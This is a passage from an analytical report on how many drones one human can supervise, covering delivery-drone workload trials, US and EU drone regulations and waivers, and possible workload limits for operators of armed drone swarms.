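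The study also shows how badly a model can predict workload. The team assumed that a pilot scans a screen more efficiently as it fills up, so that each extra drone adds less work than the one before:

$$w = a(1 + r \ln n)$$

Here a is the workload for one drone, n is the number of drones, and r, which the team set at 0.5, controls how fast workload grows. Going from 29 drones to 76 raises the expression in brackets from 2.68 to 3.17, or 18 per cent. If workload grew in proportion to the fleet, it would rise by 162 per cent. Even with this slower growth, the model predicted average scores of 78 for the small fleets and 92 for the large one, well into overload, while the sensors gave scores of about 29 for both.

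A 2025 modelling study by Giolando, Bhagat Smith and Burgess, in the *Proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society Annual Meeting*, also looked at one pilot supervising a large delivery fleet over a big city. The number of aircraft had a small effect on workload, which seemed to change mainly with the task's other visual and cognitive demands. This agrees with the Wing trials but adds little independent support, since Bhagat Smith and Burgess had worked on those too. Modelling also can't test the assumptions it starts from, and a model that assumes a logarithm like the one above will show that extra drones matter little.

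### A weather report that pilots missed

If the pilots weren't overloaded, they may have had too little to do, and a bored supervisor may be slow to notice a problem. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations* describes a working group looking for the smallest team that can oversee a growing fleet without having too much or too little to do.

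Wing's pilots reported workload near the bottom of the scale. They rated seven kinds of workload from 1 to 7, and the researchers converted the total to a percentage, so the lowest possible score was 14.3. The average of 18.4 with the large fleet corresponds to a rating of about 1.3 out of 7. The sensor estimates fell during the hour. With 24 sites and a small fleet, they averaged 34 in the first routine part, 28 in the second and 24.5 in the third. A score of 24.5 counts as normal workload here, but it would have counted as underload in the DARPA trial, where the threshold was 25.

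The bad weather arrived about 52 minutes into each trial. In the first trial, four of the six pilots gave a wrong answer to an awareness question more than two minutes later, and three were still wrong after more than five and a half minutes. Adams and colleagues think the pilots had probably not noticed the new weather report, although most of them knew roughly when to expect one.

Boredom may have played a part, but so did the display. The weather appeared as a line of aviation code. When the wind rose from 12 knots to 22, "16012KT" became "17022KT", most of the line stayed the same and no alarm sounded. The pilots spent about 4 per cent of their viewing time on this display over both trials. They did better in the second trial, when they had already faced one such change and the problem was low cloud instead of wind. The study therefore can't separate the effects of underload from those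 of a poor display and unfamiliarity.

The high awareness scores hide this problem because most questions were easy. When no crewed aircraft was approaching, pilots could name any aircraft on the map as the most erratic and be marked correct. The other questions were whether they expected to change the system's status, or expected it to change, in the next few minutes, and the right answer was "no". A pilot who named any aircraft and always said "no" would have answered at least 14 of the 18 questions in a trial (78 per cent) correctly without noticing any events. One pilot also failed in both trials to identify the approaching aircraft when there were two encounters.

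### Ten drones that each need two minutes

Bad weather creates a second hazard because it affects many aircraft at once. Suppose ten drones each need two minutes of a supervisor's time once an hour. If the calls are evenly spaced, one comes in every six minutes, so the supervisor has four minutes free after each call and no drone has to wait.

Now suppose a storm makes all ten call at the same moment. The first gets help immediately, the second waits two minutes and the tenth waits 18. With N drones that each need s minutes, the average wait is

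$$\bar{W} = \frac{s(N-1)}{2} = \frac{2 \times 9}{2} = 9 \text{ minutes}$$

The supervisor works for 20 minutes of the hour in both cases, so utilisation is 33 per cent, less than half the 70 per cent threshold from the missile experiment. The fan-out equation is even less useful for predicting overload. Each drone flies alone for 58 minutes and then needs two minutes of help, so fan-out is 58/2 + 1 = 30. If a storm made all 30 drones need help at once, the last would wait 58 minutes.

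What matters in the storm is how long the drones can hold out. If each has ten minutes of battery left, one supervisor can finish helping five of them in time. The number of supervisors needed to finish all ten within T minutes is at least

$$m = \frac{Ns}{T} = \frac{10 \times 2}{10} = 2$$

With five minutes of battery, the number of supervisors needed rises to five, because each drone takes two minutes and a supervisor can finish only two in that time. The formula gives four, which would be enough only if supervisors could split a drone's two minutes between them. A company could share a few reserve supervisors among several cities, since a storm over Dallas won't usually coincide with one over Atlanta. Reserves help less with a software fault that affects every city at once.

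Monk and colleagues measured a small version of this problem. When a single aircraft needed to change course, pilots responded in about 12 to 16 seconds, even if they had been looking at a different one. When two aircraft needed to change course together, pilots responded to the one they had already selected in about 17 seconds and to the other in about 30. Some didn't realise there was a second conflict until its alarm became more urgent. The second alarm still came early enough in these tests, but there were never more than two conflicts at a time.

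Wing avoids the queue by using one pause for every drone, so a storm takes one decision whether the fleet has ten drones or a hundred. This works as long as the drones in the air can safely finish their deliveries. If the wind were too strong for that, the pilot might have to decide which drones should land immediately and where, and those decisions could queue. The trials did not include the order to land, so they tested a relatively easy kind of fleet-wide emergency.

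### Warnings a supervisor can feel

An alarm would probably have helped with the weather report, but supervisors already have much to watch and listen to. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings that people feel through a vest. Eighteen students and researchers at Cranfield University monitored a simulated car and, separately, a simulated drone. After about ten seconds of uneventful travel, a tone sounded and up to three other vehicles approached at 15 metres a second. The participants then reported how many had approached, from where and in what order.

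They did this with only four camera views, with only the vest and the screens off, and with both. The vest vibrated at a spot that matched the direction of each approaching vehicle. For the drone, it also showed whether the danger came from above or below. After each trial, the participants rated their awareness and workload.

| | Car: awareness | Car: workload | Drone: awareness | Drone: workload |
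|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens only | 21.3 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 5.4 |
| Vest only | 23.7 | 4.6 | 21.5 | 5.5 |
| Screens and vest | 25.5 | 4.8 | 21.5 | 5.8 |

Monitoring the drone led to lower awareness and higher workload than monitoring the car, and both differences were statistically significant. Dangers could come from 14 positions at three heights around the drone but only eight positions around the car, so the result reflects a more complicated scene as well as a different vehicle. The vest significantly raised awareness without significantly changing workload.

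Oddly, people felt more aware with the screens off than on. The vest may have signalled exactly what they had to report, while with the cameras they had to search for it. But participants rated their own awareness, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are closer to a measure of confidence than of accurate knowledge. On the questions about understanding the situation, only screens and vest together did significantly better than screens alone. A vibration can direct someone's attention to a danger, but they may still need a picture to work out what it is.

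The experiment didn't test underload, because a danger appeared after a few seconds each time and a tone announced it. It also didn't test supervision of a fleet. Three vibrations in a row are easy to follow, but 30 would probably be hard to tell apart. In early tests, even a few dangers at once caused confusion when the vibrations swept across the body. Monk and colleagues' pilots also asked for more distinct sounds when several aircraft were in conflict. In a storm, one warning that the whole fleet has the same problem would make more sense than a separate alarm for each drone.

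### Why the answers are so far apart

The biggest difference between the studies is whether each extra aircraft requires more decisions from the operator. The Ames pilots had to route, time and retrieve every aircraft themselves. The Langley operators were thinking about aircraft that each had a flight plan, a departure time and possible emergencies. One drone operator in the video study by Zhang and colleagues said that with more than four drones, they had to divide their attention between batteries and cameras. Wing's pilots did almost nothing for individual drones. They watched the same sky and weather report whatever the size of the fleet, and one action applied to every drone.

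Stopping also has different consequences for delivery drones and air taxis. If a Wing pilot pauses deliveries unnecessarily, some parcels arrive late. An air taxi carrying passengers needs somewhere to land, and its supervisor may have to arrange this with air traffic control while two other flights continue. Politowicz made a similar point to Aerospace America, saying the number depends on "What are you asking the operator to do?"

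Some of the gap comes from the methods. The Langley researchers collected opinions about an unfamiliar screen, and people may expect supervising ten aircraft to be harder than it is. The Wing researchers tested experienced staff on their employer's own system and left out the order to land and most of the talking. Correcting for both would probably narrow the gap but not close it, since Monk's pilots showed a measurable loss with only five aircraft.

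A fairer comparison would test the same pilots with the same fleet twice, once letting them pause all the drones together and once requiring a separate landing decision for each drone. In the second test, Wing's pilots could go from having 76 drones that need no help to having 76 that need it urgently within a minute. If they handled the drones one at a time and each took two minutes, the last would wait two and a half hours.

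## The US civil rule of one pilot per drone

In the United States, the default legal ratio for small commercial drones is one pilot per drone. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying, set this limit in section 107.35 of its drone rules in 2016. It has since let some companies fly up to 30 drones per pilot, and it has proposed a framework for long-distance flights that would not set one ratio for all operators.

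### Whom the rule covers

Section 107.35 covers the person handling the controls, the remote pilot in command (who is legally responsible for the flight) and any visual observer (who helps to watch the drone and the sky). None of them may take part "in the operation of more than one unmanned aircraft at the same time". If the river port were in the United States and its four drones were civilian, it would need four pilots, and four observers if each pilot wanted one.

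The limit covers civil drones that weigh less than 55 pounds, according to eCFR's *Part 107*, the government's online text of the rules. Recreational flyers and air carriers come under other rules. Wing, for example, flies its deliveries as an air carrier, so section 107.35 doesn't stop its pilots from supervising dozens of drones.

The original wording barred anyone from "operating" more than one drone at once. Since a company can be an operator, this could have meant a company with two pilots couldn't fly two drones. The FAA corrected the wording in *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021). A company may now fly as many drones as it likes if each has its own pilot.

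The FAA states in its guidance to pilots that self-flying drones count towards the limit just like those a pilot steers by hand.

### Why the FAA chose one

Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft* reprints the FAA's 2016 explanation of the rule. Pilots and observers had to keep the drone in sight and watch the air around it for crewed aircraft. The FAA reasoned that a second drone would split their attention, and that each additional drone would get a smaller share of it.

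This argument is good for people watching the sky, because they can't look in two directions at once. It is weaker for supervisors at a screen, such as Wing's pilots, who did not have more crewed aircraft to watch when their fleet grew.

The FAA accepted that software might let one pilot fly several drones as a single system, which could ease the demands on the pilot's attention. But it feared that a failure in one drone, such as a lost radio link, might make the whole system break down and leave the pilot with several drones out of control.

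Commenters disagreed about the limit. Agricultural aviation groups supported it, and the Teamsters union wanted to keep it until technology could protect workers and the public from automated deliveries. Boeing argued that highly automated swarms could already fly safely. Amazon said the FAA wrongly assumed constant manual control, and asked for a rule letting one person fly several drones after showing that it was safe.

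The FAA received more than 4,500 comments, but none included data showing that the technology was safe or mature. It also noted that none of the systems the commenters mentioned had proved their reliability in a nationally recognised testing process. The agency therefore kept the limit and allowed exceptions case by case. The missile experiment and other laboratory studies had been published years earlier, but they tested people with simulated vehicles. They wouldn't have shown that real drones and their control systems were reliable, which was the evidence the FAA wanted.

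The limit of one drone per pilot was a cautious default for a technology with little safety data. It was not based on tests of pilots flying one, two and three drones.

### What a waiver requires

A company that wants a higher ratio applies for a waiver. It must fully describe the operation and justify its claim that the operation can be safe. The FAA may then add conditions. The regulation doesn't require a workload measurement, a test of situation awareness or any other trial with pilots.

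The FAA began to grant exceptions as soon as the rule took effect in August 2016. Next TV's *Intel Opens Some Cover for Drone Operators* reports that Intel got permission for one pilot to fly multiple drones for a light show. Each of the early waivers covered one type of aircraft at one location. In 2019 AiRXOS, a part of GE Aviation, got a waiver for any type of small drone at any ordinary Part 107 location in the country, provided that the aircraft and location met an approved checklist. AviTrader's *AiRXOS receives nationwide approval for multiple unmanned aircraft operations* (2019) mentions FAA requirements on "pilot human factors", so the agency seems to have considered the pilot in that case. The article doesn't explain what AiRXOS had to show.

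Later waivers allowed very different ratios. The table draws on the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Falcon Unmanned Systems, an interview in DroneDJ (2023), and two company announcements: *Percepto Gets FAA Approval to Operate Drone Fleet with One Operator* (The Droning Company, 2023) and *Startup Granted FAA Waiver Allowing One Pilot to Fly Up to Six Drones at Once* (Design Development Today).

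| Company | Drones per pilot | Type of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Sunflower Labs | 6 | Security patrols |
| Falcon Unmanned Systems | 12 | Daytime flights at infrastructure, construction and other closed sites |
| Matternet | 20 | Delivery drones at the company's test site in California |
| Percepto | 30 | Inspection and monitoring nationwide |

The FAA judges the operation that a company proposes, so these numbers don't measure how many drones a pilot can manage. A company that needs only six drones per pilot has no reason to prove that its pilots could manage 12.

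Matternet first applied for a ratio of 1:3, and about two years later it had a waiver for 1:20. Its founder, Andreas Raptopoulos, said the company had won approval with data from its own test site. According to DroneDJ, the consultancy McKinsey considered 1:20 necessary for drone delivery to become more competitive with other transport. The test result matches that business target exactly, which deserves a closer look but doesn't prove that anything was wrong with the test. DroneDJ also notes that the waiver required a visual observer to check that the airspace was clear, and the ratio doesn't count that person.

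### Twelve drones, 31 conditions

The FAA attached 31 conditions to Falcon's certificate, which allows a high ratio of drones to pilots, and several of them address the concerns of 2016. Every drone must have its own flight controls and radio link, so one lost link shouldn't bring down the rest. The drones follow preplanned routes inside a geofence, a virtual boundary they must not cross. If something goes wrong, the control station must alert the pilot, and it must be set up for automatic emergency actions such as returning home. Each drone also carries a parachute.

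The conditions for the pilot are less demanding. Falcon must train its pilots in subjects such as emergency procedures and avoiding other aircraft, and the pilots must demonstrate their skills on the ground and in flight. But the certificate sets no limit on workload or response time, and it doesn't require pilots to show that they can cope when several drones need attention at once. Falcon's application, which forms part of the waiver, may contain evidence that they can.

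Pilots may train only under the standard rules, without the waiver, and those rules include section 107.35. Taken literally, this means a pilot can practise with only one real drone at a time and first flies 12 on the job. A simulator could fill this gap, but the certificate doesn't require one.

The pilot may take manual control of one drone in an abnormal situation, leaving the other 11 to depend on their software. This is probably fine if they are inspecting a fenced-off site in calm weather. The risk is greater if a gust of wind caused the problem, because the other drones are flying in the same weather.

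### Part 108 and the flight coordinator

On 7 August 2025, the FAA published proposed rules, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's visual line of sight. Congress gave it 16 months from that date to issue a final version. In *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, Ryan (2026) reported on 3 December that the deadline was four days away and the rule had been under White House review since 10 July.

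Under the proposal, a "flight coordinator" would oversee the drones. Nilsson (2025) explains in *The BVLOS Rulemaking* that companies could not assign a coordinator more drones than that person can safely manage, both in normal conditions and in an emergency, and that FAA-approved standards would determine what counts as safe. The proposal would thus replace a fixed ratio with a limit that depends heavily on standards to be set later.

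The wording on emergencies could be the strictest part, because a pilot who can safely watch 76 drones in normal conditions may be able to land only a few of them one by one in a storm.

The proposal contains some fixed numbers, but they apply to companies. A package-delivery permit, for instance, would cover up to 100 aircraft, so a company could stay under that cap and still give one coordinator too many drones. Larger or riskier operations would need a certificate, which the FAA would issue only after a more thorough review.

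The FAA's view of the human's role in drone safety has changed a lot since 2016. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the agency's reasons for not requiring a pilot's certificate under Part 108. The FAA argues that drones have become more autonomous and that the industry now relies more on technology than on human intervention to keep flights safe. If that is right, one coordinator can reasonably supervise many drones because there is little for the coordinator to do. But that would put the coordinator in the same position as Wing's pilots, some of whom took minutes to notice a change in the weather.

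Much of the public argument over Part 108 has been about matters other than the ratio of drones to operators. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes complaints that companies with waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight had no clear path into the new system, and that the proposal would restrict manual control. That restriction would affect the ratio, because coordinators who can't take over by hand spend less time on each drone, which raises fan-out, but they also have fewer ways to rescue a drone.

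The dispute over right of way also affects how many drones one person can supervise. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in some areas. VAI's *Part 108*, from a trade group for helicopters and other vertical-lift aircraft, argues that drones should always yield. In early 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period on this question and on the equipment that makes aircraft detectable. Moving some of the duty to avoid collisions onto crewed aircraft would leave the drones' supervisor with less to do, so a company could justify a higher ratio without improving its drones.

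### The European approach

The European Union also uses one drone per pilot as the default in some of its standard procedures. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes ready-made risk assessments so that companies don't have to write their own. One of these, PDRA-G01, covers flights out of the pilot's sight over sparsely populated areas and allows a pilot to operate only one drone at a time.

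A company that wants a higher ratio can make its own case to a national aviation authority, using a longer method called SORA (specific operations risk assessment). EASA's version of SORA includes a human-factors evaluation of the controls and displays, and riskier flights require stronger evidence. At the lowest level, the company can inspect or analyse its own interface. At the next level, it must use demonstrations or simulations, and at the highest level an outside body must witness them.

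This comes closer to testing the operator than the American waiver regulation does. But it doesn't set a maximum number of drones, because a display found suitable for 12 drones in an evaluation might also work for 15.

### Counting drones or testing pilots

A fixed ratio is easy to check when pilots have to keep their drones in sight, because an inspector in the field can see whether one pilot is flying two drones. It is harder to check in remote operations. Falcon's pilots can work from anywhere in the continental United States, so an inspector at a construction site can't see how many drones the pilot is flying elsewhere. The FAA requires the company to keep lists of its pilots and aircraft and a maintenance log for every drone, but the certificate doesn't require a record of how many drones each pilot had in the air at once.

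Fixed ratios also become outdated. The FAA was already granting exceptions to the one-drone limit when it took effect, and seven years later it approved a ratio of 1:30. Section 107.35 still limits each pilot to one drone, and the FAA was still issuing waivers in 2026.

A limit based on a demonstration can keep up with better drones, but a lot depends on the test. Suppose a company tests one pilot with 12 drones, and each drone has a 1 per cent chance of needing help during a test run. If the problems are independent, the chance that at least two drones need help in the same run is

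$$1 - 0.99^{12} - 12 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{11} \approx 0.006$$

or about one in 160. The company could complete 100 runs and still have a 54 per cent chance of never seeing its pilot deal with two problems in one run. With 30 drones, the chance per run rises to 3.6 per cent, nearly six times as high. A clean record with 12 drones is therefore poor evidence for 30, and even for 12 it may only show that the pilot was never really tested.

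The remedy is to cause several failures on purpose, as Monk and colleagues did when they put two simulated Reapers into conflict at the same time. But a company that runs its own test has an interest in choosing failures its pilots can handle. An independent tester lacks that interest but may know less about how the system is likely to fail. Either way, the company should have to repeat the test after a major software update, because the earlier result was for different software.

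Accident reports are unlikely to reveal a ratio that is too high. Under Part 107, pilots must report an accident if someone is seriously injured or loses consciousness, or if the drone causes more than $500 of damage to other property. A pilot who is busy with one drone while another crashes in an empty field doesn't have to report the crash, however expensive the drone was. The rule doesn't cover a near miss with a helicopter either. Falcon's parachutes and closed sites protect people on the ground, but they also make a reportable accident even less likely, so a pilot could be overloaded for months without a single report to the FAA.

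## Ways to write a workload limit for armed swarms

Civil regulators start with a limit on the number of drones per pilot, though they often waive it. The main US and international texts on autonomous weapons set no such limit. Some would limit how many attacks a weapon carries out by itself, and several call for realistic testing, but none includes a test of whether the person in charge can handle the workload.

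### What the existing texts limit

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version sets no operator-to-vehicle ratio, workload test or maximum number of attacks. It does require realistic testing, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. A weapon must also finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or get further input from the operator. Testers could examine workload under these provisions but are not required to.

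The directive also exempts some supervised weapons from its senior-level review, including those that defend a crewed base or ship against a saturation attack, in which the enemy sends more missiles or drones at once than the defence can easily handle. An operator is most likely to be overloaded during such an attack.

From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on a text about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December, calls on states to keep the effects of these weapons under control, for instance by limiting "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously". It also calls for realistic simulations, understandable interfaces and measures against automation bias. The draft gives no figure, and it limits the weapon's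 engagements rather than the operator's workload. For example, a limit of 20 engagements per operation would still let a swarm carry out all 20 in a minute.

The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, after late changes. At a meeting the following week, Austria complained that important paragraphs had disappeared at the last minute, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The chair's summary of the report at that meeting covers human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability, but mentions no ratio or workload test. Negotiators had accepted the December wording on engagements provisionally, and the adopted wording may differ.

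Binding rules are some way off. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November the treaty's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. For the next two years, individual governments would probably have to set any workload limit.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants much stricter rules. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes a practice worth preserving, in which a human operator supervises almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. The paper lists swarming among the trends that could erode such limits. In a later version, the ICRC (2026) recommends a treaty that restricts how long and over what area these weapons operate, how many engagements they undertake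 and what they may attack. It also says users should be able to supervise "effectively" and intervene in time, as far as feasible. This is the closest any of these texts comes to a workload standard, but the ICRC proposes no way to tell whether supervision is effective.

The same paper cites the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions as a precedent for a numerical limit. The convention bans bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives, but exempts munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if they meet other conditions, such as that each submunition is designed to find and attack a single object. This shows that states can agree on a number when they want to. A limit on operator workload would be harder to verify, because an inspector can take a shell apart to count its submunitions but can't measure an operator's attention that way.

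### What controlling a swarm can mean

A limit on vehicles per operator makes most sense if the operator controls each vehicle. Maaike Verbruggen questioned whether an operator can do so with a swarm in *The Question of Swarms Control* (2019), a paper for a European network of arms-control institutes. Verbruggen saw swarms as a serious challenge to human control because the operator no longer directs each drone and may be unable to predict what it will do.

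In *Swarm Robotics* (2020), a report for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Merel Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli accepted that nobody can control every member of a large swarm individually. They thought the discussion should turn to how people command the group and which tasks they hand over to it. Zachary Kallenborn argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2021 that armed, fully autonomous swarms should be classed as weapons of mass destruction because they combine mass harm with a lack of human control.

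Much of this disagreement goes away if controlling a drone's movement is treated separately from controlling its attacks. One person can send 60 drones to search a port without knowing which drone will take which street, as the commanders at Fort Campbell did with their robots. Attacks are different because the law of war imposes duties on the people who plan or decide on them. As the ICRC explains, they must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and must call off the attack if it turns out not to be. A civilian vehicle that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers is a lawful target only while it is used for that purpose. An order to "attack white vans near the port" can't establish whether a particular van meets that test ten minutes later.

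Ekelhof made a good counterargument in the journal Global Policy in 2019. Control over military attacks is already spread across a long targeting process, in which analysts, lawyers and planners do much of the work before a pilot takes off. The pilot who drops the bomb may know little about the target. On this view, it is a mistake to make the last person in the chain responsible for all human control. If planners have studied a radar station for a week, a swarm operator could reasonably approve an attack on it in seconds. But the argument works badly for a van that a drone found a minute ago, because nobody earlier in the chain has looked at it.

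Any workload limit may be inadequate for some swarms, because giving the operator more time wouldn't fix a swarm whose behaviour nobody can predict. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't predict, and names "certain swarm technologies" as likely examples. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a swarm of them might keep striking soldiers who were already wounded or surrendering.

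### Twenty proposals in five minutes

Suppose 60 armed drones patrol a river port and the roads around it. Within five minutes, 20 of them propose targets. For each target, the operator has to watch the video, look for civilians nearby, judge whether the vehicle is in military use, and approve or reject the attack. Each review takes 40 seconds.

The reviews add up to 20 × 40 = 800 seconds of work, and the operator has 300. At the 70 per cent utilisation threshold from the missile experiment, the number of reviews one person can complete is

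$$n = \frac{0.7 \times 300}{40} = 5.25$$

or five whole reviews, which leaves 15 proposals unreviewed. An operator who worked without a pause would finish only seven. If the proposals arrived evenly, one every 15 seconds, and the operator kept going until the end, the last would wait nearly eight minutes. A van driving at 50 km/h covers more than six kilometres in that time.

To review all 20 proposals on time, the army can add three operators, so that four people review five each. Or the one operator can spend 15 seconds on each proposal, about as long as Patriot crews had to veto a launch in 2003.

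The answer of five is only as reliable as the 70 per cent figure and the review time used to calculate it. People in the missile experiment decided which missile to send but never had to judge whether a target was lawful, so 70 per cent may be too high for this job. The review time matters even more. The operator could handle ten proposals at 20 seconds per review, but only two at 90 seconds. An army that wanted a high limit would therefore have a reason to claim that its reviews are quick.

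### A cap on vehicles

The simplest rule copies the civil one with a higher number:

> No operator may supervise more than 12 armed drones at the same time. Every aircraft that can attack a separate target counts as one drone.

The figure of 12 comes from the missile experiment. Other laboratory tests would support a limit from three to about 15, depending on the task, so there isn't enough evidence to prefer any one number.

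This cap would prevent the burst at the port because it would ground most of the swarm. It would also stop one person from using 60 drones on a quiet night when none finds a target. But it would still allow 12 drones to propose attacks within five minutes, leaving the person with 480 seconds of reviews to do in 300 seconds.

An inspector at an exercise can check a limit on drones per operator by counting drones and control stations. In wartime, outsiders might be able to count the drones overhead, but they would rarely know how many people were supervising them. An army could also easily meet the limit on paper by assigning five operators to 60 drones, 12 each, and still send every proposed attack to the only operator authorised to approve it.

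### A cap on engagement decisions

A rule could instead limit how quickly the operator has to make decisions:

> No operator may review more than five proposed attacks in any five-minute period. A drone may attack only after an operator has approved its target. An operator may stop an attack at any time.

At the port, the operator reviews five proposals, and the other 15 drones hold their fire, pass their proposals to another operator or give up the target. Without the second sentence, the cap would be dangerous in a system that attacks unless someone objects, because the drones would carry out the 15 attacks nobody had reviewed. The third sentence keeps the cap from counting every command, since an operator who had reached it could otherwise be unable to stop a mistake.

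The period over which reviews are counted matters as much as the number allowed. Five reviews in five minutes is the same rate as 60 in an hour, but a cap of 60 an hour would allow all 60 to fall within five minutes. A separate limit for the shift would still make sense, since someone who does five reviews every five minutes for eight hours will have done 480.

The evidence for this kind of rule is indirect. Queueing theory explains the delays, and experiments suggest that operators can accept automated proposals too easily. But none of those experiments measured how many targets one person can reliably judge as lawful or unlawful in five minutes. A government would need such a study before it wrote a number into law.

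Checking the rule would require a tamper-proof log of when each proposal arrived, what video the operator opened and when they decided. Most modern control stations could probably record this. The obvious way to evade the cap is to bundle targets, so that one click approves attacks on ten vans.

A decision cap could borrow a distinction that the chair of the UN experts drew at their session on 4 September, according to the UN transcript. The chair distinguished a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation that the attackers have identified, from a category within which the weapon itself selects targets. Under such a cap, one decision could cover three vehicles in a convoy if the operator has looked at all three, but approving "any truck on the coast road" would not count as a decision about any individual truck.

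Even a group of targets that the operator has identified may need more than one judgement. The ICRC accepts that attackers may weigh several strikes against a shared military advantage if the strikes serve a single goal, such as destroying the radars of one air-defence system. Otherwise, attackers must compare the expected military advantage of each strike with the civilian harm it might cause. An operator attacking ten vans in ten different streets would normally need to make ten decisions.

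An enemy could also exploit the cap by putting out five cheap decoys to use up the operator's quota. The cap adds less to this problem than it seems to, because five decoys take 200 seconds to review properly whether or not there is a cap. An operator with no cap could get through them faster only by looking at them less carefully.

### A test before the swarm enters service

Another option is to leave the number open and make the army prove it:

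> Before a swarm enters service, an independent tester must show that ordinary trained operators can handle the largest burst of proposals expected in use. The test must include unlawful targets and take place late in a normal shift. The tested rate becomes the operating limit.

Each condition addresses a weakness in earlier trials, some of which relied on the system's own developers, ran very short sessions, or measured the speed of decisions but not their accuracy. Unless a trial includes some wrong proposals, an operator who approves everything in two seconds will score very well.

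A test of whether operators reject unlawful targets has to include many such targets. If operators wrongly approve 5 per cent of them, the chance of no mistakes in n independent attempts is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5 per cent at n = 59. A tester would therefore need 59 attempts with no wrong approvals to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is under 5 per cent. Showing that it is under 1 per cent takes 299 attempts with no wrong approvals. The attempts should also be spread over many operators, because one operator's results are weak evidence of how others would perform. Experiments can't determine what error rate is acceptable, because that is a political question.

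This rule fits existing procedures better than the others. Many states already have to review the legality of new weapons, and the ICRC holds that they must do so again if a modification changes how a weapon functions or what effects it has. According to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) event notice on the website of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, armed forces specify how people and machines will interact at the procurement stage. A defence ministry could add an operator test to its contracts without waiting for a treaty. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also urged states to keep a requirement in the July draft of the final report for testing in "realistic and variable" conditions.

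Whether a test would show that a lone operator can't handle the burst at the port depends on who designs it. The operator would fail with 20 proposals in five minutes but would probably pass with four, and the army wouldn't learn how the operator performs on a busy day. A manufacturer could also supply its best crew, or pass with 20 drones and add 40 in a software update. The tested rate therefore has to become the limit, so that a test with four proposals in five minutes permits only four in five minutes.

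### Monitoring that slows the swarm

Live monitoring would adjust the limit to the operator's state at that moment:

> If the operator would need more than one minute to review the waiting proposals, or if sensors show sustained overload, the swarm must stop seeking new targets and hold its fire until the operator has caught up.

The part about waiting proposals needs no body sensors. At the port, it would take effect after 30 seconds, when the third drone makes its proposal while the operator is still busy with the first. Two proposals, totaling 80 seconds of work, would then be waiting.

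The part about overload has a weaker basis. The workload algorithm at Fort Campbell worked with incomplete data and could misclassify stress as physical effort. Such an estimate could reasonably trigger a warning or bring in a second operator, but it seems too unreliable to be the legal test for whether a weapon may fire.

Neither trigger would detect an operator who has stopped checking. If the operator clicks "approve" after two seconds each time, all 20 proposals take 40 seconds, utilisation is 13 per cent and no queue forms. The system could run at full speed and record a low workload while nobody was looking at the targets. Airports test whether baggage screeners are paying attention by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures. An army could insert fake proposals in the same way, provided that approving one could never release a real weapon.

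Slowing the swarm also uses up battery life. An operator at 70 per cent utilisation would need about 14 minutes to clear the 15 remaining proposals, and the batteries in the small drones at Fort Campbell lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. Some drones would have to fly home before the operator reached them. A commander whose troops were under fire would want to override the pause, and no army would accept a system that prevented this. But an unrecorded override would make the rule meaningless, so the log should show who lifted the pause and for how long.

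The table compares the rules in four situations. It assumes a cap of 12 drones, a cap of five decisions in five minutes, and a test that set the same decision limit.

| Situation | Vehicle cap | Decision cap | Operator test | Live monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 drones, 20 proposals, 40 seconds each | Prevents it | Stops after 5 | Stops after 5 | Pauses after 30 seconds |
| 60 drones, 20 proposals, 2 seconds each | Prevents it | Stops after 5 | Stops after 5, and may reveal the habit beforehand | Misses it |
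| 12 drones, 12 proposals, 40 seconds each | Allows it | Stops after 5 | Stops after 5 | Pauses after 75 seconds |
| 60 drones, no proposals | Forbids it | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |

The decision cap and the operator test work best together. The cap limits the decisions that cause the overload, and the test replaces guesswork in setting the cap. An operator can still approve five targets in ten seconds without exceeding the cap, and only the planted unlawful targets help ensure that those decisions are good.

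### Sixty drones or one system

Lawyers for an army could argue that a swarm is a single weapon because its drones share one control program and act on one order. The ratio would then be 1:1, and a cap on vehicles would be irrelevant.

The final UN report gives this argument some support, because its description allows a single autonomous weapon to consist of several weapons and other parts "operating together". Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated", as Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the European Journal of International Law's blog. The chair maintained that the new wording means the same. Sari doubts it, because a network can find a target with one sensor, check it with another and attack with whatever weapon is closest. The parts that make up the system may then change from one attack to the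 next, and it may be impossible to list them in advance.

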